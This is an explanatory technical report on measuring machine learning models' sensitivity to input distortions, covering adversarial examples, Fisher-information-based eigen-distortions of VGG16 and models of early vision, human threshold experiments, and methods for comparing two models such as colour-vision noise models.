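# Finding systematic weaknesses in machine learning models with input distortions that the models generate

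## Input distortions and what a model's sensitivity to them means

An input distortion is a pattern of changes to a machine learning model's input values, such as the pixel values of a photograph. Researchers distort inputs to learn which changes alter the model's output and which barely affect it. They can draw the changes at random, take them from a list of familiar corruptions such as blur, or calculate them from the model's derivatives, which show the directions in which its output changes fastest and slowest. Much of this work comes from the study of vision, where scientists wanted to know whether a computer model responds to the same changes in an image as a person does. Calculating distortions from a model can also expose weaknesses that ordinary testing misses.

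Ordinary testing measures how often a model answers correctly on held-out inputs from the same source as its training data. The score is a poor guide to how the model behaves on slightly different inputs, where two models with the same score can behave quite differently.

In this report, the base image is the unmodified input. A distortion has a direction (which values change, and in what proportion) and a size. A representation is the list of numbers that a model, or one of its layers, produces for an input.

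### Equal scores, different reactions

In the best-known demonstration, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest distortion that would make the network give a chosen wrong label. They found a distortion that was hard to see for every network and image they tried. Inputs distorted in this way are now called adversarial examples.

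Szegedy and colleagues compared two models with nearly equal scores. They trained two networks of the same kind to read handwritten digits, one with 100 units in each hidden layer and one with 200. The smaller network had a test error of 1.64 percent and the larger one 1.54 percent. They then computed distortions that made the smaller network misread every training image. The larger network misread only 6.6 percent of the same distorted images. When they computed distortions for the larger network instead, the smaller one misread 20.3 percent. The weak spots of the two networks therefore overlapped only a little. Random noise of a larger average size caused no errors in either network, so the direction of a distortion mattered far more than its size.

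*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that neural networks are vulnerable to small distortions because they behave largely linearly. In a linear model, the effect of a distortion is a sum over all the pixels, so thousands of changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output if each has the right sign. Theorists are still working on the question, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) suggests.

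Models with the same design can also respond differently to distortions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and changed only the random seed. On the standard test images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy averaged 75.9 percent with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The training data had left the networks' behaviour on pixelated images largely undetermined, so it varied with the seed.

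In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of that randomness by training pools of 100 networks and varying one source at a time. The sources were the starting weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy, but those networks disagreed more on individual inputs. Apicella and colleagues also compared maps of the input features each prediction depended on, some computed from derivatives. Networks that gave the same label for the same input could still rely on different features.

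### From derivatives to sensitivity

To compare such reactions exactly, one needs a number for how strongly a model responds to a given distortion. Let s be the base image, written as a list of K input values, and let f(s) be its representation, a list of M numbers. For a very small distortion e,

f(s + e) ≈ f(s) + Je

Here J is the Jacobian, a table with M rows and K columns. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input value j. The product Je is therefore the list of output changes.

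The usual way to reduce the list to a single number comes from statistics. It measures how well an ideal observer who sees only the model's outputs could tell the distorted image from the base image. A deterministic model gives exactly the same output every time, so the observer could detect any change in it, however tiny, which makes the measure useless. Researchers therefore suppose that each image produces a spread of possible responses r, with probability density p(r | s). If the spreads for s and s + e overlap heavily, the observer will often confuse the images, and sensitivity is low.

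The Fisher information matrix I captures this for all small distortions at once:

I = E[g gᵀ], where g is the gradient of log p(r | s) with respect to s

The gradient g tells how the log probability of a response changes with each input value, and E averages over the responses to s. To see why this matrix measures distinguishability, take the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Between p(r | s) and p(r | s + e) it is zero when e is zero. It can never be negative, so its slope at that point is zero too. The first term that remains for small e is ½ eᵀIe. Dropping the constant and taking the square root, so that a distortion twice as large gives a value twice as large, yields the definition of sensitivity that Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*,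 use:

d(e) = √(eᵀ I e)

It remains to choose the noise. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, made the simplest choice and added independent Gaussian noise of equal variance to every output. Write the noise as n and its variance as σ², so that r = f(s) + n. Then

log p(r | s) = −‖r − f(s)‖² / 2σ² + constant

g = Jᵀ(r − f(s)) / σ² = Jᵀn / σ²

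I = Jᵀ E[n nᵀ] J / σ⁴ = JᵀJ / σ²

The last step holds because E[n nᵀ] is σ² times the identity matrix. With σ set to 1, I is JᵀJ, and d(e) is the length of Je, which is how far the representation moves. Another value of σ would multiply all sensitivities by the same factor and leave their ratios unchanged.

*Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) derives the same formula from a detection task. An observer receives one noisy response and has to decide whether it came from s or from s + e. Here d(e) is the distance between the two average responses, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If s and s + e are equally likely, an ideal observer decides correctly about 69 percent of the time when d(e) = 1.

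The matrix I is usually too big to write down. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the matrix would have about 23 billion entries. Berardino and colleagues instead compute only the product of I with one distortion at a time. These products are easy to compute, and they are enough to find the distortions to which a model is most and least sensitive (its eigen-distortions).

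### What the noise assumption leaves out

Real neurons do not have equal, independent noise. Their variability often grows with their activity, and neighbouring cells tend to vary together. If the noise has a fixed covariance matrix Σ, the formula becomes I = JᵀΣ⁻¹J, and a change in the outputs contributes less to I where the noise is strong. *Comparing neural models using their perceptual discriminability predictions* (Zhou, Chun and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why the noise matters with simulated pairs of neurons. Two of the simulated representations had the same average response to every stimulus, and therefore the same JᵀJ, but their noise differed, so they made very different predictions about which changes an observer could detect.

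Recordings from mouse visual cortex suggest that leaving out the noise matters in practice. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani tried to identify which visual area a recording came from by matching its sensitivities with those of recordings from other animals. They were right 45.8 percent of the time when the formula included the measured noise, but only 22.2 percent of the time when it didn't, not far above the 16.7 percent expected by chance.

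An artificial network usually has no noise of its own, so there the assumption serves more as a way of measuring changes in the outputs. It treats a one-unit change in any output as equally important, although later layers may amplify one output and discard another. This measure is partly arbitrary. In many networks, one can multiply a hidden unit's output by ten and divide the weights applied to it by ten, which changes JᵀJ at that layer but leaves the final answers exactly the same.

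For a classifier, an alternative is to use the class probabilities, which already form a distribution and need no added noise. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) distinguishes two Fisher matrices, one for the category given the input and one for noisy neural activity. The two can differ because a distortion may change a hidden representation a lot while barely changing the class probabilities.

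### An example with three input values

For example, two hypothetical models take only three input values. At some base image, model A has I = diag(100, 81, 1) and model B has I = diag(100, 4, 1), where "diag" lists the diagonal entries of a matrix whose other entries are zero. For a distortion of length 1 that changes a single value, the sensitivity is the square root of the matching diagonal entry.

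| Distortion of length 1 | Sensitivity of A | Sensitivity of B |
|---|---|---|
| First value only | 10 | 10 |
| Second value only | 9 | 2 |
| Third value only | 1 | 1 |
| First value by 0.6, second by 0.8 | 9.4 | 6.2 |

Models A and B are both most sensitive to the first value and least sensitive to the third, with the same numbers in each case, so comparing only these extremes would not reveal a difference. They differ in their sensitivity to the second value, which has to change by about 0.11 to move A's representation by one standard deviation of the noise, and by 0.5 to move B's.

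The example also shows how a test set can fail to reveal such a difference. Suppose A multiplies its inputs by 10, 9 and 1, and B multiplies them by 10, 2 and 1, which gives the two matrices above. Suppose also that both models choose a label from the first output alone, and that the second input value is the same in every test image. A and B then agree on the label of every test image, so their accuracy is identical. On these images, their representations differ only by a constant shift in the second output.

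### Similar over many images, different around one

Comparing models' representations instead of their scores does not necessarily help. Two popular methods are representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA). RSA measures the distance between a model's representations of every pair of images and compares these distances with those in another model. CKA scores how well two sets of representations match, from 0 to 1. It first subtracts the average of each output, which removes the constant shift in the example, so it would give A and B a score of 1. RSA would also find no difference between them.

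Feather and colleagues call this kind of similarity global, since it is usually measured on natural images that are relatively far apart. A model's local geometry is the pattern of its sensitivities in all directions around one image. Models that are similar in one sense may differ in the other, and Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large. They also show the gap in small trained networks. Networks with small starting weights learned to stretch their representations near the boundaries between classes, while those with large starting weights stayed close to their random initial state. A standard comparison that rotates one set of representations onto the other found the two kinds of network nearly identical, but comparing JᵀJ at each input separated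 them clearly.

Conversely, CKA rated two representations from Zhou and colleagues' simulated neurons as almost completely dissimilar, although both predicted the same ability to detect small changes.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, looked for consequences in behaviour. They trained digit classifiers with and without pushing hidden units to specialise in single digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 percent, and neither RSA nor CKA showed a significant difference. On strongly blurred digits, however, the ordinary networks were right 31.8 percent of the time and the specialised ones 28.2 percent. The gap is modest and heavy blur is a large distortion, so the experiment is better evidence of hidden differences in general than of sensitivity to very small changes.

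Models with similar representations can still assign different labels to the same input. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) studied ImageNet classifiers after adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to cause errors. As the training got stronger, the networks' representations became more alike, but their labels agreed less often. The disagreement arose in the final classification layer.

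Global measures are still useful. When Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani matched corresponding layers across separately trained networks, CKA, an older global measure, did at least as well as their best sensitivity-based method, succeeding 94.4 percent of the time compared with 93.8 percent.

### When a difference is a failure

The sensitivities 9 and 2 show that A and B differ, but not that either model is wrong. A's high sensitivity is worrying if the second value records the brightness of an irrelevant background, while B's low sensitivity is worrying if that value records the short stroke that distinguishes one digit from another. Judging whether a difference is a failure requires a standard outside the models, such as human perception, a correct label or performance on real photographs.

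Human perception is a suitable standard for questions about whether a distortion is visible. An experimenter gradually increases the distortion and records the detection threshold, the size at which people can reliably tell the distorted image from the original. Guessing in advance what people will see is risky. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the distortions that several networks produced for one image could bring out recognisable shapes, in one case a frog, although the usual account of adversarial examples is that people see nothing meaningful in the distortion.

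Checking a model against correct labels is a stricter test. Szegedy and colleagues could call the changed predictions errors because a change too small to see does not normally turn one kind of object into another. A large change in a representation is not an error by itself, since the label may stay the same. If two classifiers give different labels to an image with only one correct label, at least one of them must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

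Agreement does not prove correctness either. D'Amour and colleagues also ran their 50 networks on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. Average accuracy was 25.9 percent, and pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 50.9 percent of the photographs. On average, then, a pair agreed on 49.1 percent but could both have been right on at most 25.9 percent, so they gave the same wrong answer to at least 23 percent. A search for disagreements would have missed these errors.

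Real photographs also matter because a camera may never produce a calculated distortion. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating in advance what a model ought to do and then testing it on inputs chosen to check that expectation. They applied this to ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in images of the retina and differ only in the random start of their final training stage. Accuracy varied more between networks on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the networks gave almost equally well-calibrated probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their calibration differed clearly on the new type, so at least one of them was miscalibrated there. Such an error is systematic because it recurs over a class of inputs that one can describe, here the images from one type of camera.

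## One model against human observers: eigen-distortions of VGG16 and of models of early vision

Berardino and colleagues introduced eigen-distortions in 2017 to test whether image models are sensitive to the same changes as people. Software that compresses or enlarges images needs a measure of how different two images look. Comparing pixel values directly works badly. Berardino (2018), in *Hierarchically Normalized Models of Visual Distortion Sensitivity*, a doctoral thesis that continues the work, reprints eight altered versions of one photograph that have the same mean squared error, the average squared difference from the original's pixel values, yet some look almost untouched and others badly damaged. By 2017, researchers had begun to use the distance between the images' representations in an object-recognition network instead.

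Adversarial examples had already shown that networks can react strongly to changes that people cannot see, so it was unclear whether a network's representation would be a better guide. Berardino and his co-authors therefore computed the distortions to which each model was most and least sensitive, and measured how strong each had to be for a person to notice it. Eero Simoncelli, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, had published a forerunner of this idea with Zhou Wang in 2008. Their method alters an image so that one quality measure changes while another stays the same.

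### From eigenvalues to thresholds

An eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix I is a direction e that the matrix scales without turning, so that Ie = λe, where λ is the eigenvalue. If e has length 1, then eᵀIe = λ, and the model's sensitivity to e is √λ. Among all distortions of length 1, the model is most sensitive to the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue and least sensitive to the one with the smallest. These two eigenvectors are the model's eigen-distortions.

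Now suppose that an observer with the same sensitivities notices a distortion once its effect on the representation reaches a fixed level β. A distortion of size α along e has an effect of α√λ, so the detection threshold is

T(e) = β / √λ

Nobody knows β for a human observer, since it depends on the noise in the visual system and on the viewing conditions. It cancels when one divides two thresholds:

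T(least noticeable) / T(most noticeable) = √(λ_max / λ_min)

For model A in the earlier example, the largest and smallest eigenvalues are 100 and 1. If people had A's sensitivities, their detection threshold for the least noticeable distortion would be ten times their threshold for the most noticeable one.

The 2017 paper derives the result from a lower bound on the threshold in any direction u, T(u) ≥ β√(uᵀI⁻¹u), which holds for every observer who relies on the model's noisy responses. Human thresholds can exceed the bound, as long as they do so by the same factor in both directions. *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information* (2026) uses similar reasoning to predict which colours people can tell apart, but its formula amounts to T(u) = β/√(uᵀIu). The two formulas differ for most directions but agree for eigenvectors of I, so the choice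 between them does not affect a test with eigen-distortions.

### Finding the two distortions

The photographs in the experiment had 386 by 512 pixels, or 197,632 input values, so the full matrix would again be too big to store, at about 156 gigabytes. An experimenter could not test people on all 197,632 directions, which is another reason to pick only the two extremes.

To find them, Berardino and his co-authors used power iteration, a method from 1929. It starts with random noise v and repeats two steps:

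1. Multiply v by I. Since I = JᵀJ, this means computing Jv, a list as long as the representation, and then multiplying the result by Jᵀ, which gives a list as long as the image. A computer can do both without storing J or I.
2. Rescale the result to length 1 and use it as the new v.

The random starting pattern contains a little of every eigenvector, and each round multiplies each part by its own eigenvalue. For model A, with eigenvalues 100, 81 and 1, parts that start out equal are in the ratio 100 to 81 to 1 after one round. After 20 rounds, the second part is only 1.5 percent of the first, and the third is practically zero. The pattern is then almost entirely the most noticeable distortion, and the length of Iv before rescaling gives its eigenvalue.

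A second run finds the least noticeable distortion, using the matrix I with λ_max subtracted from every diagonal entry. The subtraction lowers every eigenvalue by λ_max without changing the eigenvectors, so A's eigenvalues become 0, −19 and −99. The direction that had the smallest eigenvalue now has the largest in absolute value, so the same two steps converge to it.

However, convergence can be slow. Model B's eigenvalues of 100, 4 and 1 become 0, −96 and −99, and after 20 rounds the unwanted second part is still 54 percent as large as the third. A large network may have many eigenvalues that are tiny compared with the largest, which causes the same problem. Duong (2021), in *Reproducing Berardino et al., 2017 (Eigendistortions)*, allowed up to 2,000 rounds for a model of early vision and 5,000 for an object-recognition network. Duong also computed several extreme eigenvectors at once, because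 this made the calculation converge faster.

Sometimes a model has no single least noticeable distortion. The documentation of plenoptic, an open-source Python package that includes the method, gives the example of a linear model that turns 25 input values into 10 outputs. At least 15 of the 25 eigenvalues must be zero, and any mixture of the zero-eigenvalue directions leaves the output unchanged. Power iteration therefore found a different least noticeable distortion from the one an exact calculation found, although both found the same most noticeable one. This matters when testing people, because they may easily see one such mixture and hardly see another.

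### Measuring human thresholds

The base images were six photographs, labeled parrot, hats, bikes, houses, boats and door on the project page of Berardino and colleagues. On each trial an observer saw the original and a distorted version in random order, for one second each, with a half-second blank between them. The observer then had to say which looked more distorted. Someone who could see no difference would be right half the time.

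Each observer did 120 trials for each distortion. Three correct answers in a row made the distortion smaller, and a mistake made it larger. The experimenters then fitted a smooth curve to the share of correct answers at each size. The threshold was the size at which the observer was right 75 percent of the time. The fit allowed for lapses of attention, and the experimenters discarded the data when it implied lapses on more than a fifth of the trials.

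The score for a model is

D = average of ln [T(least noticeable) / T(most noticeable)]

where the average runs over observers and photographs, and both distortions come from the model under test. If people see the two equally well, D is 0. If they need ten times as much of the one that the model rates least noticeable, D is about 2.3. As a baseline, the experimenters used a model whose representation is simply the pixel values. It is equally sensitive in every direction, so they gave it random noise as its distortion.

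A higher D indicates a better match because the ratio of human thresholds is greatest for the two distortions that people find hardest and easiest to see. A model with the same two extremes would reach that maximum. D tests only how well the model's two directions are chosen, not whether its eigenvalues predict the right ratio.

### Deeper layers of VGG16 matched people less well

The first network in the experiment was VGG16, a widely used object-recognition network published in 2015. Berardino and his co-authors computed eigen-distortions at six depths, from just before the first pooling step to after the last. Pooling shrinks a layer's output by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Ten observers took part.

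The early layers, especially the first and third of the six, matched human sensitivity better than the three deepest ones. With depth, the distortions predicted to be most noticeable generally became easier for people to see, which by itself would have raised D. But the distortions predicted to be least noticeable also became easier to see, because the deep layers hardly responded to some patterns that people saw readily. According to Berardino, the eigenvalues make the mismatch look even worse, because the threshold ratio they predict grew with depth while the measured ratio shrank.

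The 2017 paper offers two possible explanations. Training to recognise objects may have taught the network to ignore too much, or the architecture may discard the information however the network is trained. The deepest of the six layers has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, so some changes to the image cannot affect its outputs. Its least noticeable distortion is therefore an arbitrary choice among many, as in the linear example, which makes its low score harder to interpret than the other layers' scores.

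Ignoring visible noise can help a classifier, since noise rarely changes what an object is, but it is a defect in a measure of how similar two images look. The thesis shows the practical effect in a separate exercise. An optimisation program adapted a high-contrast photograph to an ordinary screen while keeping a chosen layer's representation as close as possible to that of the original scene. The result lost subtle shading when the program used early layers of VGG16, and gained swirls that were not in the scene when it used deep layers. Only two people ranked the results, but these faults are easy to see in the pictures.

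### Building models of early vision

VGG16 might have done poorly because it had learned the wrong task or because it had the wrong structure. To separate these explanations, Berardino and his co-authors trained models with different structures on the same task. They used TID-2008, a database of distorted photographs with human ratings of how bad the distortions look. For an original s and a distorted version s′, a model's prediction was the distance ‖f(s) − f(s′)‖. They trained each model to maximize the correlation between these distances and the ratings. The training set had 900 pairs and the test set another 800.

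One candidate was a generic network with four layers of small filters and 436,908 parameters. Another was a version of VGG16 that left the filters unchanged and fitted only 13 weights, one for how much each convolutional layer contributed to the distance.

The remaining four models imitate the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex. Each adds something to the one before:

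- **LN** (linear, nonlinear) takes a weighted average of brightness around each point and subtracts 0.8 times an average over a second, usually wider, area. It thus responds mainly to spots that are brighter than their surroundings. Its two parameters set the sizes of the areas.
- **LG** (linear, gain control) divides the filter's output y by local brightness: y₁ = y / (1 + aL), where L is the average brightness nearby. The weight a and the size of the neighbourhood bring the number of parameters to four.
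- **LGG** adds a second division, by local contrast: y₂ = y₁ / (1 + bC), where C is the square root of the local average of y₁². It has six parameters.
- **On-Off** runs two LGG channels side by side, one for bright spots and one for dark spots, each with its own settings. It has twelve parameters.

All four end with the function log(1 + eʸ), a smooth way of setting negative values to zero.

The divisions make sensitivity depend on the image. Where bC is 9, for example, the second division reduces the output to a tenth, so an added pattern generally has less effect in a busy part of the photograph than in a smooth one. People also find noise harder to see in busy areas. LN has no such divisions, and its eigen-distortions were practically the same for every photograph, with noise of one fineness spread over the whole image. On-Off's eigen-distortions were patches whose position and fineness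 depended on the photograph's content.

### Nearly equal on ratings, far apart on eigen-distortions

On the held-out ratings, the generic network did best and On-Off came close to it.

| Model | Parameters fitted to the ratings | Correlation with held-out ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Generic network | 436,908 | 0.86 |
| Weighted VGG16 | 13 | 0.84 |
| LGG | 6 | 0.83 |
| On-Off | 12 | 0.82 |
| LG | 4 | 0.74 |
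| LN | 2 | 0.66 |

Nineteen observers then judged the eigen-distortions of all six models, and the order changed completely. LG, LGG and On-Off all scored significantly higher than the generic network and the weighted VGG16, and higher than any single layer of VGG16. LG outscored the generic network despite its lower correlation (0.74 against 0.86). Within the LGN family, models with more components matched people better. The generic network did somewhat worse than the early layers of the original VGG16, which were not trained on the ratings, although a different group of observers judged each.

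*Visibility of eigen-distortions of hierarchical models*, by Berardino, Laparra and colleagues, reports a pilot study with a single observer. The scores are base-2 logarithms, so a score of 1 means a twofold difference in thresholds. On-Off scored 8.57, and two generic networks scored 3.68 and 2.19. The observer therefore typically needed about 380 times as much of On-Off's least noticeable distortion as of its most noticeable one, but only 13 and 4.6 times as much for the two networks. Both networks had a correlation of 0.86 with held-out ratings, against 0.83 for On-Off. Another observer might give different figures, but only a very unusual one would produce a gap that large by chance.

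### Why held-out ratings missed the difference

Testing on held-out pairs, a form of cross-validation, showed that the generic network had not merely memorised its 900 training pairs. But the training and test pairs contained the same kinds of distortion, because image-processing engineers had filled TID-2008 with the ones they met most often. A model could predict ratings for all of these and still have quite unrealistic sensitivities to distortions in other directions. The generic network could easily do so, since it had 436,908 parameters and only 900 training pairs.

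Berardino and his co-authors conclude that building knowledge of the visual system into a model's structure helps it generalise. Having few parameters is not enough, since LN had the fewest and did worst in its family. The comparison within that family is the best evidence for gain control in particular, because the models share training data and differ by one component at a time.

The case against generic networks is weaker. The experiment included only one network trained from scratch on the ratings, and a larger database might have corrected its sensitivities. A referee of the paper by Berardino and colleagues also pointed out that people saw only distortions computed from that network's final layer. VGG16 matched people better in its early layers, so the generic network might have too.

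One could also object that each model was tested only on its own distortions. In the thesis, Berardino addresses this by reusing the data. He gave every model the eigen-distortions of all the others, at the same size, and compared the resulting distances with the average human thresholds. LG, LGG and On-Off again matched people best, and the third layer of VGG16 matched them much less closely. When he included all the sizes the observers had seen, On-Off explained their answers best.

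However, no model predicted its own threshold ratio exactly. LGG came closest, but both LGG and On-Off, the models with the best directions, predicted smaller ratios than people showed.

In his thesis, Berardino also checked whether the result depends on assuming equal noise in every output. He recomputed some eigen-distortions with Poisson noise, whose variance equals the average response and which is closer to the variability of real neurons. On-Off's distortions hardly changed, because its divisions keep the outputs, and therefore the noise, at similar levels. The distortions from VGG16's third layer changed a lot and looked worse to him. He did not measure human thresholds for the new distortions.

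### What two directions and six photographs cannot show

For each model and photograph, the experiment tested the two extreme directions out of 197,632. Models that differ only in the directions between these extremes, as A and B do, would get the same score. Feather and colleagues, who make this criticism, later compared the same four models of early vision using distortions chosen to distinguish them. A referee in 2017 had called the extremes "informative but limited" and doubted that they could show which representation is closer to human perception overall.

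The thresholds show that VGG16's deep layers are insensitive to patterns that people see. Six photographs are also too few to show which kinds of image cause the worst mismatches, for example whether faces are worse than landscapes.

A model can also score well and still fail systematically, as a preliminary follow-up in the thesis shows. Ten observers looked at four computer-generated scenes in which Berardino had rotated an object, changed how much light it reflected, moved the camera sideways or zoomed in. He scaled each change to the same length as the computed distortions. On-Off's two eigen-distortions were the easiest and the hardest to see of all, as they should be. Random noise was easier to see than any of the four natural changes.

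On-Off explained people's answers better than plain pixel differences for the change in reflected light and the sideways camera movement. It was no better for the rotated object and worse for the zoom. Berardino attributes these poorer results mostly to small shifts in position. On-Off compares two images point by point, so moving an edge slightly changes the model's representation a lot, while people hardly notice. He suggests adding a stage modelled on cells in the visual cortex that tolerate such shifts. The weakness is easy to describe and probably affects many images, yet On-Off's excellent score on its own eigen-distortions did not reveal it.

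### Later use of the method

In 2021, Duong used plenoptic to recompute the eigen-distortions of On-Off and of an early layer of VGG16 for the parrot photograph. This shows that others can repeat the calculation with public software. The reproduction did not include an experiment on people, which Duong says a rigorous comparison would need.

The package has made the method easy to apply to newer networks, and the Vision Sciences Society's *plenoptic* (2025) advertised a workshop on it for researchers in neuroscience, psychology and machine learning. Users still have to check whether the least noticeable distortion is unique. The package's tutorial computes eigen-distortions for two layers of ResNet18, an object-recognition network, from a colour image with 49,152 input values. The deeper layer has 32,768 outputs, so at least 16,384 independent directions leave it unchanged to a first approximation.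 The tutorial displays one arbitrary choice among them as the least noticeable distortion, and a human threshold for that pattern would be a poor guide to thresholds for the others.

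## Two models against each other: colour vision and autoencoders

Eigen-distortions cannot distinguish the hypothetical models A and B, because both models predict the same most and least noticeable distortions. Zhou and colleagues addressed this in 2023 by computing distortions from two models at once. They searched for the two distortions on which the models differed most, then asked an observer which was easier to see.

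### The cost of measuring human sensitivity

A more thorough approach is to measure a person's detection thresholds in every direction and see which model predicts them better. Researchers have done this for colour, which has only two dimensions at a fixed brightness. In 1942 MacAdam published an analysis of more than 25,000 colour matches by a single observer. The observer adjusted one colour until it looked the same as another, and the spread of the matches gave an ellipse around each of 25 colours. Each ellipse is longer in the directions where the observer was less sensitive to changes in colour.

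Newer methods need fewer trials. *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* maps the thresholds across a whole plane of colours with about 6,000 trials for each of eight people. A program picked informative trials as the experiment went along, and the analysis assumed that sensitivity changes smoothly from one colour to the next. As a check, each person did another 6,000 trials by a conventional method, which was enough to measure only one direction at each of 25 colours. The two sets of thresholds had an average correlation of 0.84.

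Images have far more dimensions. A small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 input values. Even if human sensitivity around such an image depends on only 30 independent patterns of change, as Zhou and colleagues assume, recovering it would take on the order of 300,000 threshold measurements (10,000 × 30). At two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours per person, or about five years of full-time work for one image. Without the assumption, the matrix of human sensitivities has about 50 million separate entries, and measuring them at the same pace would take more than 1.6 million hours.

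### Maximising the ratio of two sensitivities

For any distortion u, one can divide A's squared sensitivity by B's:

R(u) = uᵀI_A u / uᵀI_B u

Doubling u multiplies the top and the bottom by four, so R depends only on the direction of u. Where R is largest or smallest, its gradient is zero. Differentiating the fraction and setting the result to zero gives

I_A u = λ I_B u, where λ = R(u)

This is a generalized eigenvalue problem. If I_B has an inverse, multiplying both sides by I_B⁻¹ gives an ordinary eigenvalue problem, I_B⁻¹I_A u = λu. Relative to B, A is most sensitive to the distortion given by the eigenvector with the largest λ and least sensitive to the one with the smallest λ. Feather and colleagues call these two distortions the generalized eigen-distortions. If B's representation is the pixel values themselves, I_B is the identity matrix and the two are A's ordinary eigen-distortions.

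For A and B in the example, the calculation is short, because both matrices are diagonal.

| Distortion of length 1 | A's squared sensitivity | B's squared sensitivity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value only | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Second value only | 81 | 4 | 20.25 |
| Third value only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The method picks the second value, where A is 4.5 times as sensitive as B and the ratio of their squared sensitivities is 81/4 = 20.25. No mixture of the three values has a higher ratio, because a mixture's ratio is a weighted average of 1, 20.25 and 1. The first value, the third value and every mixture of those two tie for the smallest ratio, so the experimenter has to choose the other distortion from among these.

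A ratio is more suitable than a difference because the overall scale of a model's sensitivities is arbitrary, as it depends on how much noise one assumes. If one assumes less noise for A, so that all its sensitivities become ten times as large, the ratio is still largest for the second value. But the difference between the squared sensitivities is now largest for the first value (10,000 − 100, against 8,100 − 4 for the second), even though the models differ on that value only in scale.

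The ratio also has a drawback, because it can be large when both sensitivities are tiny. An observer might then see only distortions that are too large for the calculation, which assumes very small ones.

Zhou and colleagues write their ratio with the inverse matrices, I_A⁻¹ and I_B⁻¹, which they treat as predicted thresholds. Their version has the same extreme values, but usually at different distortions, unless the two matrices share eigenvectors, as A's and B's do.

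### How one answer selects a model

The observer sees the base image and two distorted versions of it, and says which distortion is more noticeable. If A is relatively more sensitive to that distortion, A wins on that image; otherwise B wins. The experimenter only needs to know which threshold is lower, not what either threshold is, so one trial can be enough, whereas Berardino and his co-authors used 120 trials for each distortion.

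A single answer can be wrong because someone who can barely see either distortion will partly guess. Testing many base images reduces the effect of these guesses on the overall result.

The sizes of the distortions are a more serious problem. The rule compares the thresholds in the two directions without adjusting them, which is equivalent to showing both distortions at the same length. With A and B, this can select the wrong model. Suppose an observer has exactly A's sensitivities, which are 10 for the first value and 9 for the second. If one distortion changes the first value by 1 and the other changes the second value by 1, the change to the first value is easier to see, so the rule selects B. But B's sensitivities are 10 and 2, so both models predict that the change to the first value is easier to see, and the result doesn't distinguish between them.

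Changing the sizes solves this. If the second value changes by 2.36 instead of 1, A's sensitivity to that change is about 21 and B's is about 4.7. Both have a sensitivity of 10 to the change in the first value, so the models now predict opposite answers. Such sizes always exist if the ratio of A's sensitivity to B's differs between the two distortions. Feather and colleagues later adjusted sizes for a similar purpose, until a given model was equally sensitive to both distortions.

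### Models that ignore some distortions

If B does not respond to some distortions, I_B has no inverse and the ratio can become infinite. Zhou and colleagues describe two ways to handle this.

One is to describe the input with fewer numbers, for example by cropping the image or by varying only its contrast. If g(s) is the shorter description, the experimenter compares the models' matrices for g(s), which may well have full rank. The matrix for the original input follows from the chain rule:

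I(s) = J_gᵀ I(g(s)) J_g

Here J_g is the Jacobian of g. In the colour experiment, each colour has two coordinates instead of the light's full spectrum, so the matrices are only two by two.

The alternative is to search among the distortions that one model ignores:

- e₁ is the distortion to which B is most sensitive among those with I_A u = 0.
- e₂ is the distortion to which A is most sensitive among those with I_B u = 0.

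The other model's sensitivity usually determines which of the ignored distortions to use, whereas the choice was arbitrary for the deepest layer of VGG16. Comparing two models also removes most of the problem with sizes. A predicts that e₁ is invisible and e₂ is visible, and B predicts the opposite, so the models disagree whatever the sizes. But a person who can see both distortions might still answer differently if one were larger.

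### Two noise models for colour vision

The first application compares two explanations of MacAdam's ellipses. Both start from the three types of cone cell in the eye, which are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths, and both assume that a cone's average response is proportional to the light it receives. They differ only in the noise. If a small change of colour alters the average responses of the three types by Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃, and the noise variances are v₁, v₂ and v₃, then

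d² = Δ₁²/v₁ + Δ₂²/v₂ + Δ₃²/v₃

One model has Poisson noise, so the variance of each response equals its average, because the number of photons that a cone absorbs varies at random in this way. In *Derivation of human chromatic discrimination ability from an information-theoretical notion of distance*, da Fonseca and Samengo (2016) report that this randomness alone accounts for 87 percent of the variation in the ellipses. They fitted only two numbers, the share of short-wavelength cones and the light level. The other model has Gaussian noise with the same variance at every response level, meant to reflect the noise in the cones' own signals.

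The models make different predictions because a one-unit change in the response has a larger effect in the Poisson model when the response is weak. That change is 0.1 standard deviations at an average response of 100 and 0.2 at an average response of 25. In the Gaussian model, it has the same effect at both levels.

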